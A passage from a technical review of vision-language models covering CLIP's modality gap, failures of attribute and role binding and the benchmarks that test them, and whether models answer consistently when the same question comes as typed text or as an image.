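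In their "mixed comparisons" method, the researchers swap some image and text embeddings before computing the loss, so that some of the wrong matches for an image are other images. The model can then no longer lower its loss by moving all captions away from the images as a group. With 1% mixing, the gap shrank to 0.12 and ImageNet accuracy rose slightly. With 50% mixing, the gap shrank further, but accuracy fell below its starting point.

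Two models in the table have the same gap of 0.12 but differ by more than ten points on ImageNet. The size of the gap is evidently a poor guide to quality, which depends on what else a method changes to reduce the gap.

An earlier, cruder method adjusts embeddings after training by using the raw difference between the two modalities' averages to move both to a common mean. Dhimoïla and colleagues found that this degrades performance, and Yi and colleagues attribute such losses to the arbitrary way shifting rearranges the embeddings. If the shift is not orthogonal to the differences among captions, it lengthens some caption embeddings more than others, which can change which caption is closest to an image. Chowers and colleagues avoid this by first removing the part of the shift that lies along those differences.

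Dhimoïla and colleagues take a more selective approach, using a sparse autoencoder, a network that expresses each embedding as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. They train it to favour features that are equally strong in images and text. In six CLIP-type and SigLIP-type models, most features were active for both modalities. A handful of very strong features were active for only one, and these behaved like a fixed label for "image" or "text". Others tracked quirks such as bad cropping in pictures.

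When the researchers deleted the single-modality features, the image and text embeddings merged, whereas shifting the means had not merged them. Retrieval barely changed in five of the six models, with differences of about 0.02 or less on the researchers' measure of recall, but the smaller CLIP model changed by 0.125. The comparison also starts from the autoencoder's reconstructions, which capture only 74% to 89% of the variation in the original embeddings, so switching to them could lose some accuracy before any features are deleted.

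These repairs all act on the pooled embeddings of models that only match images with text. They can help a search engine, a classifier or a content filter that compares such embeddings. They don't change the patch vectors that an assistant such as Qwen3-VL uses, so any evidence linking a modality gap to unsafe answers has to come from measurements inside the language model.

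## Matching the parts of a scene without matching their arrangement

A model can find every dose and age group on a medicine label and still pair the doses with the wrong age groups. Researchers call this a failure of binding, which means identifying what belongs to what. Binding covers attributes (which of two shapes is red), positions (which object is on the left) and roles (who is chasing whom).

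A simple scoring rule can match every part of a scene and still miss the binding. Suppose a picture shows a red cube and a blue sphere. For each word w in a caption, the rule looks for the image region r that fits it best, gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and adds up the results:

$$S = \sum_{w} \max_{r}\, m(w, r)$$

The correct caption, "red cube, blue sphere", scores 4 out of 4, and so does the swapped caption, "blue cube, red sphere", because the picture contains something red, something blue, a cube and a sphere. More accurate recognition of regions wouldn't help, since all eight matches are already correct. The rule would have to check whether both words of a pair fit the same region, for instance by multiplying m("red", r) by m("cube", r) before choosing the best region. The correct caption would then score 2 and the swapped one 0.

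CLIP doesn't compute this sum, but its training rewards something similar, because a random batch rarely contains both a caption and a version of it with the words swapped. Kawamura, Inoue and colleagues (2025) point out in *PowerCLIP* that losses that align single regions with single words can have the same weakness, because they miss meaning that spans several regions.

### Tests of binding and their flaws

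Thrush, Jiang and colleagues introduced Winoground in 2022. Each item has two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order, and the model has to match each caption to its image. All the models they tested scored near chance. The next year, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues released ARO, which alters captions to test how models handle attributes, relations and word order in more than 50,000 cases. BLIP was one of the models that failed. It preferred "the grass is eating the horse" to the correct caption with 81% confidence, according to *Inference-Time Structural Reasoning for Compositional Vision-Language Understanding* (2026).

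That caption also illustrates a flaw in ARO. Many of its wrong captions are so odd that a language model could reject them without seeing the picture. SugarCrepe replaced them with fluent, plausible ones. A later version, SugarCrepe++, addresses a different weakness by adding a second correct caption in other words and requiring a model to score both above the wrong one. *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) reports that methods trained on deliberately altered captions lose much of their advantage under this rule. In a 2026 comparison of 22 models, one such method, CLoVe, had the highest score on SugarCrepe, at 84.9%, but the lowest on SugarCrepe++, at 56.1%, compared with 65.5% for an unmodified CLIP of the same size.

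That comparison comes from *CompoSET* (Delisle and Perona, 2026), which also identifies a problem with the images in earlier tests. The two pictures in a Winoground item come from separate searches of a photo library, so they can differ in setting, layout and style. Paired pictures in Winoground and similar tests differ in about 97% of their pixels, and a model may succeed or fail for reasons unrelated to binding. Delisle and Perona instead generated 80 realistic scenes and changed one thing at a time, producing 1,776 pairs that differ in about 8% of their pixels.

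Their main score, like Winoground's, uses the four similarities between two images and two captions. A model passes an example if both correct pairings score higher than both wrong ones. Four of the 24 possible orderings meet this condition, so random scores would pass 16.7% of the time. All 22 models, like CLIP, compare one vector for the image with one for the text. The best, a SigLIP 2 model, passed 13.9% of the examples, which is below chance.

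A model with no sensitivity to the change could score even further below chance. If it chooses the same caption whichever image it gets, it will always be wrong for one of the images and pass 0% of the time. Delisle and Perona found this kind of bias in CLIP on a different test, where the model chose "on" correctly 92.2% of the time but "under" only 22.3%. A score of 13.9% therefore reflects some ability, and very low scores don't show that a model prefers the wrong arrangement, although the researchers interpret them that way.

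The models generally passed more often when an edit changed part of a scene than when it only rearranged the parts. When a single object changed colour, the 22 models passed between 17.2% and 52.4% of the time. When two objects exchanged colours, 21 of the 22 passed at most 5.8% of the time. The exception was DreamLIP, which learned from detailed captions split into several short ones per image and passed 18.6% of the time. None of the 14 models with detailed results passed more than 3% of the time when two people or animals exchanged roles. A content filter built on such embeddings could therefore recognise a weapon and two people but confuse the attacker with the victim.

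### What CLIP's embeddings contain

These failures could occur because the embeddings lack the binding information, or because they contain it in forms that don't match between image and text. To distinguish between these causes, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, used three sets of computer-generated scenes with two objects each. CLEVR has coloured cubes, spheres and cylinders. PUG:SPAR has pairs of animals, but the colour or texture of each depends on whether it stands on the left or right, so the researchers built PUG:SPARE, in which colour and position are independent.

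When CLIP had to choose between the correct caption and one with the colours swapped, it was right 58% of the time on CLEVR, 53% on PUG:SPAR and 50% on PUG:SPARE, where guessing would give 50%. For each kind of object, the researchers then trained two linear probes to name the object's colour, one using only image embeddings and the other only text embeddings. A linear probe is a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers. The test scenes contained combinations of objects that were absent from the training data.

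On the three datasets, the probes were right 96%, 99% and 95% of the time on image embeddings, and 100%, 99% and 100% of the time on text embeddings. Random guessing would be right 12% or 25% of the time, but this baseline is too lenient because on CLEVR, a classifier given the colours present but not which object had which would be right about 56% of the time.

A stricter control used encoders trained only to list the colours in a scene. Probes on these encoders reached 66% for images and 85% for text. CLIP's results exceed this control by a wide margin for images and a smaller one for text.

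As scenes grew to ten objects, accuracy fell from about 90% to about 60% for images but stayed above 80% for text. Images gave a better result in an experiment borrowed from psychology, in which the researchers showed CLIP pictures full of green spheres and red cubes. Half of the pictures also contained a single red sphere, which could be identified only by its combination of color and shape, since every picture contained other red objects and other spheres. A linear classifier on the image embeddings detected the red sphere more than 80% of the time with up to 35 objects, but comparing the same embeddings with captions did no better than guessing.

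### Repairing the match with one matrix

If both embeddings contain the binding but encode it differently, a translation between them should restore the match. Koishigarina and colleagues tested this with LABCLIP, which leaves both encoders unchanged and multiplies the text embedding by a learned matrix A before the comparison:

$$s(\text{image}, \text{text}) = f_{\text{image}}^{\top}\, A\, f_{\text{text}}$$

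The matrix A starts as the identity, which gives CLIP's ordinary score. Training is contrastive, and each batch includes extra captions with swapped or shuffled words as wrong answers. For the larger CLIP model, A has about 590,000 learned numbers, compared with 428 million in the encoders. A matrix can only rotate, stretch or shrink existing differences between embeddings, so it cannot separate two captions whose embeddings are identical. A large improvement is therefore good evidence that the encoders had already captured the binding.

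The table shows the percentage of correct choices. It includes a version of LABCLIP trained without the altered captions. "Retrained encoders" means that the researchers, or the developers of the earlier model NegCLIP, updated CLIP itself using altered captions.

| Test | CLIP | LABCLIP | LABCLIP without altered captions | Retrained encoders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 58 | 95 | 95 | 100 |
| PUG:SPAR | 53 | 97 | 97 | 100 |
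| PUG:SPARE | 50 | 94 | 90 | 100 |
| ARO, attributes | 63 | 69 | 64 | 71 |
| ARO, relations | 63 | 82 | 59 | 81 |
| SugarCrepe, swaps | 62 | 74 | 69 | 75 |

On the generated scenes, the matrix recovers nearly everything, even without altered captions. Before the translation, the image and text probes for CLEVR relied on quite different directions in the embedding space, with a cosine similarity of 0.20. The translation raised the similarity to 0.75. For these scenes, both modalities contained the information, but the match between them failed.

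The evidence from photographs is weaker. When LABCLIP is trained without the altered captions, its gains on ARO nearly vanish or turn into losses. ARO's wrong captions are made by similar swapping and shuffling, so part of LABCLIP's improvement there may come from learning to recognize altered captions. More than half of the gain on SugarCrepe's swaps remains without them, which is harder to explain this way. LABCLIP also became slightly worse at classifying pictures of single objects.

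### Why the two encoders disagree

The test scenes for LABCLIP were new, but the objects in them were generally familiar. A red cube in a test scene, for example, had usually appeared in training beside something else. In a follow-up paper, *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) asked what happens with objects that never appear in the training data.

They first found that a scene's embedding is roughly the sum of one vector for each object. Subtracting the vector for a red cube and adding the one for a blue cube gives an embedding that behaves like that of the same scene with a blue cube instead. Each object's vector is mostly the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector, plus a remainder specific to that combination. Both captions in the cube-and-sphere example have the same colour and shape vectors, so only the remainders can distinguish them.

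In CLIP these remainders don't seem to follow a simple rule. Uselis and colleagues trained small networks to predict a scene's embedding from a list of its colours and shapes, then tested them on objects absent from training. The predicted image embeddings usually revealed the right colours and shapes, but revealed the right objects less than 20% of the time. If each encoder has in effect memorised a separate code for each combination, there is no reason to expect the two encoders' codes to match, and a matrix fitted on some objects may not work for others.

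Encoders compared through single vectors can still learn binding. The researchers trained pairs of encoders from scratch on artificial scenes and tested them only on unseen objects. With 400 possible objects, the encoders needed to see about half of them before they recognised the others reliably. With 2,500 or more, about 30% was often enough, and with 125,000, accuracy jumped from below chance to nearly perfect as the share seen rose from 30% to 40%. In the successful models, the vectors for colour and shape combined by multiplication, much as in the repaired scoring rule above. Natural photographs cover combinations far less evenly, so it is unclear how much ordinary training data would achieve the same result.

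### Models that receive every visual token

The language model in an assistant such as Qwen3-VL works from separate visual tokens, so it never makes the comparison that fails in CLIP. This should help if the patches hold binding information that pooling obscures. *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (2026) supports the idea that they do, using a small probe that selects locations in the image. *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (2024) reports that models that generate text extract more visual information than CLIP does from the same vision encoder.

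The advantage is clearest for swaps. *CORE* (2026) reports SugarCrepe++ scores for an 8-billion-parameter embedding model and a Qwen3-VL reranker of the same size, which processes the image and caption together. When the wrong caption named a different object, the embedding model scored 94.7% and the reranker 97.7%. The scores were 65.3% and 88.9% when the caption swapped attributes, and 46.1% and 74.3% when it swapped objects. The models also differ in training, but a general difference in ability would not obviously produce a much larger gap on swaps than on replacements.

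Results on the older and newer matching tests also favour joint processing, though unevenly. On Winoground, the best open system reached 66.0% in March 2026 by filtering its answers over several turns with a graph of who does what to whom. On a sample of 200 CompoSET items, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 42.5%, about three times the best CLIP-type score, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash passed only 13.0% and 12.0%. The comparison with CLIP is only approximate because these three models answered multiple-choice questions instead of producing similarity scores. None of the three is now among the most capable models. The multiple-choice format also made answers depend on image order. Gemini chose the right image 76.5% of the time when it came first and 30.0% when it came second, which the researchers offset by asking each question in both orders.

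A model that receives all the tokens may still use the wrong ones. In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) gave Qwen2-VL-7B a grid of coloured shapes and a caption describing all but one, which the model had to complete. They found that the model's middle layers determine the missing object's position, and later layers use that position to look up the colour and shape. When they swapped the position signals of two objects inside the model, it gave the other object's colour 93% to 99% of the time.

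These signals weaken when objects resemble each other. On grids of nine objects, accuracy fell from 99% for distinctive objects to 89% for objects that shared colours and shapes. On grids of sixteen, it fell from 79% to 59%. Replacing the weak position signal with a stronger one from distinctive scenes recovered about half of the loss. So here too the model failed to use information it had, but the failure occurred in looking up an object inside the language model. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) traces spatial binding mainly to the vision encoder and secondarily to the language model. It also reports that amplifying these signals corrected errors.

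*Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) found a related problem in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. When the model searched for a green T, its attention went mainly to objects that shared one feature with the target, such as green Ls and red Ts. The researchers trained one copy of the model to answer directly and another to list each object's coordinates, colour and shape before answering. Both became nearly perfect at finding a single target among 50 objects. With several targets, which should be easier, only the listing copy still did well, apparently because the other had learned a shortcut. In a counting task where training included at most ten objects, the direct-answer copy's accuracy fell to 0% on larger numbers, while the listing copy still counted well.

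Listing objects one by one lets the model bind one set of features at a time, but makes the answer longer. The researchers had to generate the example lists separately for each task, which they consider impractical for general use. When counting people and things in real photographs, listing still helped with larger numbers, but both copies of the model did poorly even with numbers they had been trained on.

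## Whether the same content gets the same answer as image and as text

A typed question and an image of its text contain the same words, so they are well suited to testing whether a model treats the same content consistently in both forms. A photograph and its caption are less suitable because they never carry exactly the same information, and when a model handles them differently, the caption may be the cause.

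### One question in three formats

*Same Content, Different Answers* (van Sprang, Samson and colleagues, 2025) introduces two benchmarks for measuring this kind of consistency, REST and REST+ (for Render-Equivalence Stress Tests). In REST, a model gets each question in three formats: as typed text, as a picture of the whole question, and as a mix of the two. In the mixed format, the model might get the story of a word problem as a picture and the final question as typed text.

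The questions come from MMLU (general knowledge), ARC (school science), GSM-Symbolic (arithmetic word problems) and a new test, SOEBench, which has 150 small systems of equations. For example, a model might be given A + B = 7, 2A − B = 2 and B + C = 9 and have to find 3B − A + 2C, which is 19. In every format, the researchers told the models to reason step by step.

A model that misreads a picture of a question will give different answers, so van Sprang's team tried to remove reading errors. They left out questions longer than 800 characters or with special mathematical notation, and rendered the rest in clear black type on white. They also asked each model to transcribe every picture, and the main scores count only questions where it got every letter and digit right.

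The transcription check shows that a model can read an image, but not that it read the image correctly while answering, because it transcribes and answers in separate runs. This limitation matters less when the image comes before the instructions, because the causal mask then ensures that the language model gets the same visual information in both runs. Any difference lies in how the model used that information.

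### The three measures on ten questions

Let N be the number of questions and c(q) the number of formats, from 0 to 3, in which the model answers question q correctly. The three measures are

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{\#\{q : \text{same answer in all three formats}\}}{N}$$

$$\text{cross-modality failure} = \frac{\#\{q : 1 \le c(q) \le 2\}}{\#\{q : c(q) \ge 1\}} \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{\#\{q : c(q) \ge 1\}}{N}$$

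Suppose a model answers ten questions as follows.

| Number of questions | Text | Mixed | Image | Same answer in all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | right | right | right | yes |
| 2 | right | wrong | wrong | no |
| 1 | right | right | wrong | no |
| 1 | wrong | wrong | wrong | yes |

The model answers six of the ten questions correctly in every format and gives the same wrong answer to another in every format, so agreement is 7/10. It answers nine correctly in at least one format, so coverage is 9/10. It fails three of those nine in some other format, so cross-modality failure is 3/9.

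Giving the same wrong answer across formats counts as agreement, which can matter a lot for weak models. DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny, the weakest model in the study, gave consistent answers to 20.3% of the word problems. Its coverage and failure rate imply that it solved only about 0.2% of them in all three formats, so nearly all of its consistent answers were wrong.

Comparing accuracy between formats can hide inconsistency. InternVL3-14B, an open model, scored 82.9% on MMLU with text and 83.0% with images. Yet its cross-modality failure was 17.8%, because it often missed different questions in different formats.

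### What 15 models did

Agreement ranged from 6.6% for DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny to 90.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The table shows eight of the 15 models. All figures are percentages and cover only the questions the model could transcribe.

| Model | Agreement, REST | Agreement, REST+ | Word problems, text | Word problems, mixed | Word problems, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 90.7 | 67.6 | 95.1 | 93.7 | 94.1 |
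| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.3 | 65.7 | 95.6 | 94.9 | 94.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 84.7 | 69.4 | 93.6 | 93.1 | 93.0 |
| InternVL3-14B | 78.4 | 72.1 | 91.2 | 91.9 | 93.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 75.8 | 53.2 | 91.3 | 87.7 | 88.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 54.3 | 63.8 | 79.4 | 60.1 | 50.5 |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 | 11.3 | 76.5 | 55.8 | 54.5 |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny | 6.6 | 5.8 | 15.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny had the lowest score, which reflects its limited ability more than inconsistency. It got 29.5% on MMLU as text, where guessing would give 25%, and a model that guesses will seldom give the same answer three times. Microsoft's Phi-4 is a better example of inconsistency because it solved 85.9% of the word problems in at least one format but only 36.7% in all three. For about half of the problems, its success depended on the format. Even GPT-5-mini had a cross-modality failure rate of 8.7%.

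Reading errors explain little of the inconsistency in REST. Including the questions that a model had transcribed wrongly changed each model's agreement by at most 1.6 points. Larger models aren't reliably more consistent. The 78-billion-parameter version of InternVL3 scored 80.8%, compared with 78.4% for the 14-billion version, but a 72-billion Qwen2.5 model scored slightly below the 32-billion version.

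All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and most are the smaller, cheaper members of their families. The researchers ran the newer closed models with extended reasoning off or at its lowest setting. We therefore can't assume these scores apply to the strongest models of late 2026.

Models usually did best with text. On MMLU, 12 of the 15 models did better with typed questions than with pictures of them. The difference could be large. On word problems, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 79.4% with text and 50.5% with images. The exceptions, mostly from the Qwen and InternVL families, did about as well with images or slightly better.

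Models may do better with text because they had already seen these well-known questions as text during training. SOEBench tests this explanation with new puzzles. Nine models did better with text and six with images, and many of the differences amount to one or two puzzles out of 150. The larger differences include Gemma 3 4B's fall from 75.2% with text to 57.4% with images and the smallest InternVL3 model's rise from 14.0% to 33.3%. These results are more mixed than Van Sprang's team suggest when they conclude that models inherently perform better with text. The new puzzles do show that inconsistency persists without prior exposure, since Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave the same answer to them in all three formats only 13.3% of the time.

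### Resolution, colour and the number of visual tokens

REST+ tests whether the appearance of text in an image affects a model's answers. It presents each of 1,085 MMLU questions as ten images, nine using three fonts at three resolutions and one in colour. A model counts as consistent on a question only if it gives the same answer to the typed version and to every image it can transcribe.

Requiring eleven answers to match is stricter than requiring three, which helps to explain the lower scores on REST+. If a model independently gave its usual answer to each version 97% of the time, all three answers would be the usual one 91% of the time, but all eleven only 72% of the time. GPT-5-mini's agreement on MMLU questions fell from 85.8% in REST to 67.6% in REST+, and some of this fall would have occurred even if the new pictures were no harder.

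Low resolution hurts agreement mainly by making text harder to read. From the highest resolution to the lowest, the share of pictures that Claude Haiku 4.5 transcribed perfectly fell from 94.3% to 57.4%, and its agreement fell from 76.3% to 53.6%. Among the pictures it could transcribe, agreement didn't fall. GPT-5-mini's agreement still fell from 84.0% to 75.1% after this correction, while Gemma 3 12B became more consistent at low resolution. These comparisons are rough because the pictures that a model can still read at low resolution may contain easier questions.

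The colour result is weaker than it looks. Every model did better with at least one colour than with black text, and 13 of the 15 did better with red. But each question appeared in only one of six colours, so each colour covers about 181 different questions, and a score on that many typically varies by about three points by chance. All the models also got the same questions in red. If those questions happened to be slightly easier, nearly every model would score higher with red even if colour had no effect. Harder questions in blue could likewise explain why 10 of the 15 models did worse with blue than with black. Comparing each colour's results with typed versions of the same 181 questions would show whether the differences come from the colour or the questions.

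Developers care about the number of visual tokens because a picture of a page can use fewer tokens than its text. DeepSeek-OCR, built for this purpose, packs about ten text tokens into one visual token and still reads 97% of the text correctly. Reasoning about the text is a different task, and only one model in REST+, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, did better with images while using fewer tokens, about 104 visual tokens against 142 for the typed question. InternVL3-14B had the highest agreement but used roughly 1,600 visual tokens where the text took about 160.

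### Reading first, then reasoning

Writing out the text in an image before answering could help a model that can read the picture but reasons better from text. Van Sprang and colleagues found that this step helps some models and harms others. GPT-5-mini gained about one point on each of the four tests. Phi-4 gained 9.0 points on ARC, a school science test, but lost 4.0 on equations. Qwen2.5-VL-32B gained 10.1 points on equations but lost 3.5 on MMLU. DeepSeek-VL2-Small lost about 13 points on both MMLU and ARC. The smallest InternVL3 model gained more than 11 points on word problems but fell from 33.3% to 9.3% on equations.

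All of these models transcribed and answered in one step. In *Reading, Not Thinking*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) also tried two steps, in which a model transcribes the image and then receives its own transcript as a typed question. They tested seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems.

| Model | Typed text | Picture plus typed instruction | Picture only | Transcribe and solve together | Transcribe, then solve separately |
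|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95.8 | 85.1 | 96.5 | 77.9 | 68.2 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 95.3 | 95.2 | 95.3 | 87.6 | 94.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 95.1 | 4.5 | 94.9 | 0.0 | 96.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.6 | 39.6 | 30.7 | 18.0 | 94.8 |
| InternVL3-8B | 78.0 | 49.5 | 42.5 | 0.0 | 87.9 |

For Qwen3-VL-8B, separating transcribing from solving removes the whole deficit, so its transcripts must contain what it needs to solve the problems. But the same procedure lowered GPT-5.2's score by 28 points compared with the picture alone, and several models scored zero on writing code, apparently because their transcripts lost the indentation. The zeros in the column for doing both steps together probably reflect models that stopped after transcribing or put the answer where the scoring program couldn't find it.

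Sun's team argue that presenting a question as an image makes models reason less. Qwen3-VL-8B's answers averaged 618 characters when the question was text but only 32 when it was an image, too few to work through a word problem. Calculation mistakes also rose from 11.1% to 16.7% of all errors.

A comparison with REST supports this account for word problems. Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 4.5% in the table and 93.0% on a very similar test in REST, both times with pictures and typed instructions. The prompts in REST included an instruction to reason step by step, which probably explains the difference. If so, the inconsistency that remained in REST must have some other source, unless models sometimes ignored that instruction.

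Sun's team go further and claim that images leave a model's knowledge and logic intact, because knowledge and logic errors made up about the same share of all errors as they did with text. That doesn't follow, because if a model makes twice as many errors and the share due to faulty logic stays the same, it makes twice as many logic errors.

The study's best evidence comes from retraining only the language model inside Qwen3-VL-8B. The training data paired pictures of word problems with the correct solutions Qwen3-VL-8B had produced when the same problems were typed. Accuracy on pictures rose from 30.7% to 92.7%, almost the same as on text. Since the image encoder didn't change, it must already have been supplying enough information.

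*Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) similarly finds that when a passage contradicts what a model learned in training, the model can transcribe it almost completely from an image and still use it differently than if it were given as text.

### Real documents, chessboards and newer models

Part of the inconsistency may arise because models are rarely sent a question on a plain white image, so Sun's team tested screenshots of Wikipedia pages and pages of scientific papers. On questions about the papers, GPT-5.2 scored 77.3% with page images and 51.9% with text, and four other models also did better with images. On the Wikipedia questions, however, GPT-5.2 scored 97.5% with text and 71.7% with a screenshot that included the instructions. Page images also preserve headings and layout that plain text loses, so the two versions differ slightly in content.

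Results also depend on which fonts the images use. In REST+, most models' accuracy varied by less than two points between fonts, but Sun and colleagues found swings of up to 47 points, with the largest losses from a font that imitates handwriting. The studies may differ because the three fonts in REST+, one of them cursive, were easier to read. Sun and colleagues suggest instead that they differ because REST+ measures consistency, which seems less likely because REST+ also reports accuracy for each font.

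In one test without rendered text, Van Sprang's team asked yes-or-no questions about chess positions, such as whether a white bishop could capture a black pawn in one move. They gave each position as a photograph, a diagram or text. GPT-5-mini scored 61.5% with photographs, 94.0% with diagrams and 96.4% with text, so its main difficulty was with photographs of a real board rather than with images in general. Across six models, the share of questions answered the same way in all three versions ranged from 58.5% to 77.5%, compared with 25% for random answers.

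Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested much newer models on a related kind of consistency. Their benchmark has 544 simple prompts in families of four, each with an original question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The five best of 18 models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. When they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and all the variations in a family, the same five averaged 85.8%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%.

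These variations are different questions, so the benchmark doesn't show whether the newest models treat typed and pictured text alike. Strong models still failed unpredictably on easy tasks in the benchmark, especially visual ones. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text. The figures probably overstate how often models fail on everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only original questions that at least one of five recent models had got wrong at least once.

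REST's agreement score compares only one answer per format, without repeated trials to measure how much a model's answers vary within a format. A model that sometimes changes its answer to the same typed question will therefore appear inconsistent across formats even if the format makes no difference. Van Sprang's team reduced this problem by switching off random variation where they could, but GPT-5-mini has no such control, so some of its 9.3% disagreement may be ordinary variation between runs.

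### Similar embeddings and consistent answers

Van Sprang and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models. They took 1,000 photographs of objects, pictures of the objects' written names, and the names as text. For each input, they averaged the internal states of its tokens into one vector. They measured how often an image's vector was more similar to the text vector for its own name than to any other text vector, and took the best result over all layers. Open models that scored higher on this matching test also had higher agreement in REST.

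The abstract of their paper describes a possible mechanism in which inconsistency arises when images and text occupy distinct regions of the embedding space. The matching test measures this separation poorly because, as with the modality gap in CLIP, shifting all the text vectors together can leave every best match unchanged. A model could therefore have a wide gap and a perfect matching score.

The correlation rests on at most eleven open models, which differ in size, age and training. Better models tend to score higher on both tests, and agreement in REST also rises with scores on MMMU, a general test of questions with images. Greater ability could thus produce both better matching and more consistent answers, without either causing the other. Van Sprang and colleagues acknowledge that causation is an open question and suggest testing it directly by training a model so that its image and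 text states become more similar, then checking whether its agreement rises.

### Predicting disagreement and producing it

Cho and Park (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models*, did intervene inside models, though with audio and images instead of text and images. They tested three models that accept both, including Gemma-4-E4B and MiniCPM-o 4.5 from 2026. Each model answered the same multiple-choice questions twice, once from a sound and once from a picture. The two answers differed for 23% to 70% of the questions, depending on the model and the type of question. Some of this disagreement may arise because a sound and a picture can't match as exactly as typed words and an image of those words.

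Cho and Park worked with the model's internal state h just before it outputs the letter A, B, C or D. They trained a probe to predict from h which letter the model was about to choose, right or wrong. Only differences between the four letters' scores affect the prediction, so the probe needs just three directions in the space of internal states. Together these directions form what Cho and Park call the answer subspace. If the columns of a matrix Q are three perpendicular directions of length 1 that span it, the part of the state outside it is

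$$r = h - QQ^{\top}h$$

Next they trained a second probe to predict whether a model's two answers would differ, using only r from the audio run and r from the image run. They took the probe's two most important directions as the disagreement subspace.

Disagreement was partly predictable from outside the answer subspace. The second probe was 66% to 73% accurate, compared with 50% to 65% for a probe restricted to the answer subspace, with both outcomes weighted equally so that guessing would give 50%. A fixed offset between modalities did not explain this signal. The direction that separates audio from image states was nearly perpendicular to the disagreement subspace, and removing the average difference between the two kinds of state changed the probe's accuracy by at most 0.3 points.

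That finding doesn't rule out an effect of the offset on disagreement. An offset that is the same for every question can't be used to predict which questions will produce disagreement, but it could still make disagreement more common overall. The finding is therefore consistent with the correlation in REST, which compares whole models rather than questions within one model.

To find out which directions affect behaviour, Cho and Park added a shift to the state and let the model finish:

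$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha\,\sigma\,u$$

In this formula, u is a unit vector in the chosen subspace, σ is the typical spread of states in that subspace, and α is the strength of the shift. At the highest strength, α = 40, shifts in the answer subspace changed 83% to 100% of answers, while shifts in the disagreement subspace changed at most 5%, about as few as shifts in random directions.

The next test used questions that a model had answered the same way from the sound and from the picture. Shifting the answer subspace in only one of the two runs made the answers differ for 77% to 100% of these questions. When both runs received the same shift, the answers differed for only 5% to 25%, because the two answers usually changed together.

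The contrast between the two subspaces is partly due to scale. In one model, the spread σ was 7.24 in the answer subspace and 0.84 in the disagreement subspace, so a shift of the same strength was almost nine times longer in the answer subspace. Shifts of about equal length, at strength 5 in the answer subspace and 40 in the disagreement subspace, changed 9% and 1.5% of that model's answers, respectively. The answer subspace still has the larger effect, but the gap is much smaller than 98% against 1.5%.

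Shifts of this size also take the model well outside its normal range. At strengths of 5 or less, shifting one run produced less disagreement than shifting both, the opposite of the main result.

A larger problem is that the answer subspace is, by construction, where the model's chosen letter can be read off. Shifting the state towards another letter late in the computation changes the letter, and doing this in only one of two runs makes them disagree. The experiment shows where the disagreement appears, but not why a sound and a picture with the same content lead to different letters. When Cho and Park applied the shift before the answer had formed, it changed at most 3 answers in 100, so whatever starts the divergence must work differently from their shift.

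Cho and Park note that the signal that predicts disagreement may only reflect how hard the question is. A model is more likely to change its answer between formats when it is unsure, so a probe can predict disagreement by detecting hard questions, without detecting anything about modality. Testing this would require repeated runs in a single format. If the signal also predicted when a model disagrees with itself on two sounds or two differently worded texts, it would be a sign of general uncertainty. The signal would also be of little use as a warning, because the probe needs the internal states from both runs, and by then the two answers can be compared directly.

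## What models do when image and text disagree

When an image shows a label with a dose of 5 ml but the user writes 15 ml, the model needs three abilities to handle the questions the user might ask, and it can have one without the others. If the user asks whether the two doses agree, the model has to notice the conflict. If the user asks which dose is on the label, it has to report what is in the image without mixing in the text. If the user asks how much to take, it has to judge which source to trust.

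No fixed rule can settle whether a model should rely on the image or the text. Suppose a photographed medicine label shows a dose of 5 ml, but the user types 15 ml. The model should answer 15 ml if the bottle is old and the user copied the dose from a new prescription, but 5 ml if the user misread the label.

*SIGNPOST-Bench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures both mistakes by asking 20 models to estimate where photographs were taken. The text is writing inside the picture, such as shop signs and street names, which can conflict with evidence from buildings, roads and terrain. In a photograph from Holland, Michigan, for example, the signs could suggest the Netherlands while the rest of the scene points to North America.

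An image-editing model produced four altered versions of each of 5,111 photographs. Erasing the writing in the photographs made every tested model worse at guessing the location, by an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale that gives half marks for a guess 138 km off. Models that ignored the writing would therefore lose useful evidence. But when the writing was replaced with text that pointed to a different place, the median error rose from 282 km to 1,347 km. Depending on the model, 6.5% to 20.1% of guesses fell within 50 km of the false location.

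Some of this increase in error occurred even without a false place name. Compared with erasing the writing, replacing it with unrelated text that didn't indicate a particular location increased the average error by 959 km, and replacing it with conflicting text increased the error by 1,577 km. Clumsy editing is unlikely to be the main reason, because replacement text that suited the location reduced the error by 379 km.

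### The pull towards text

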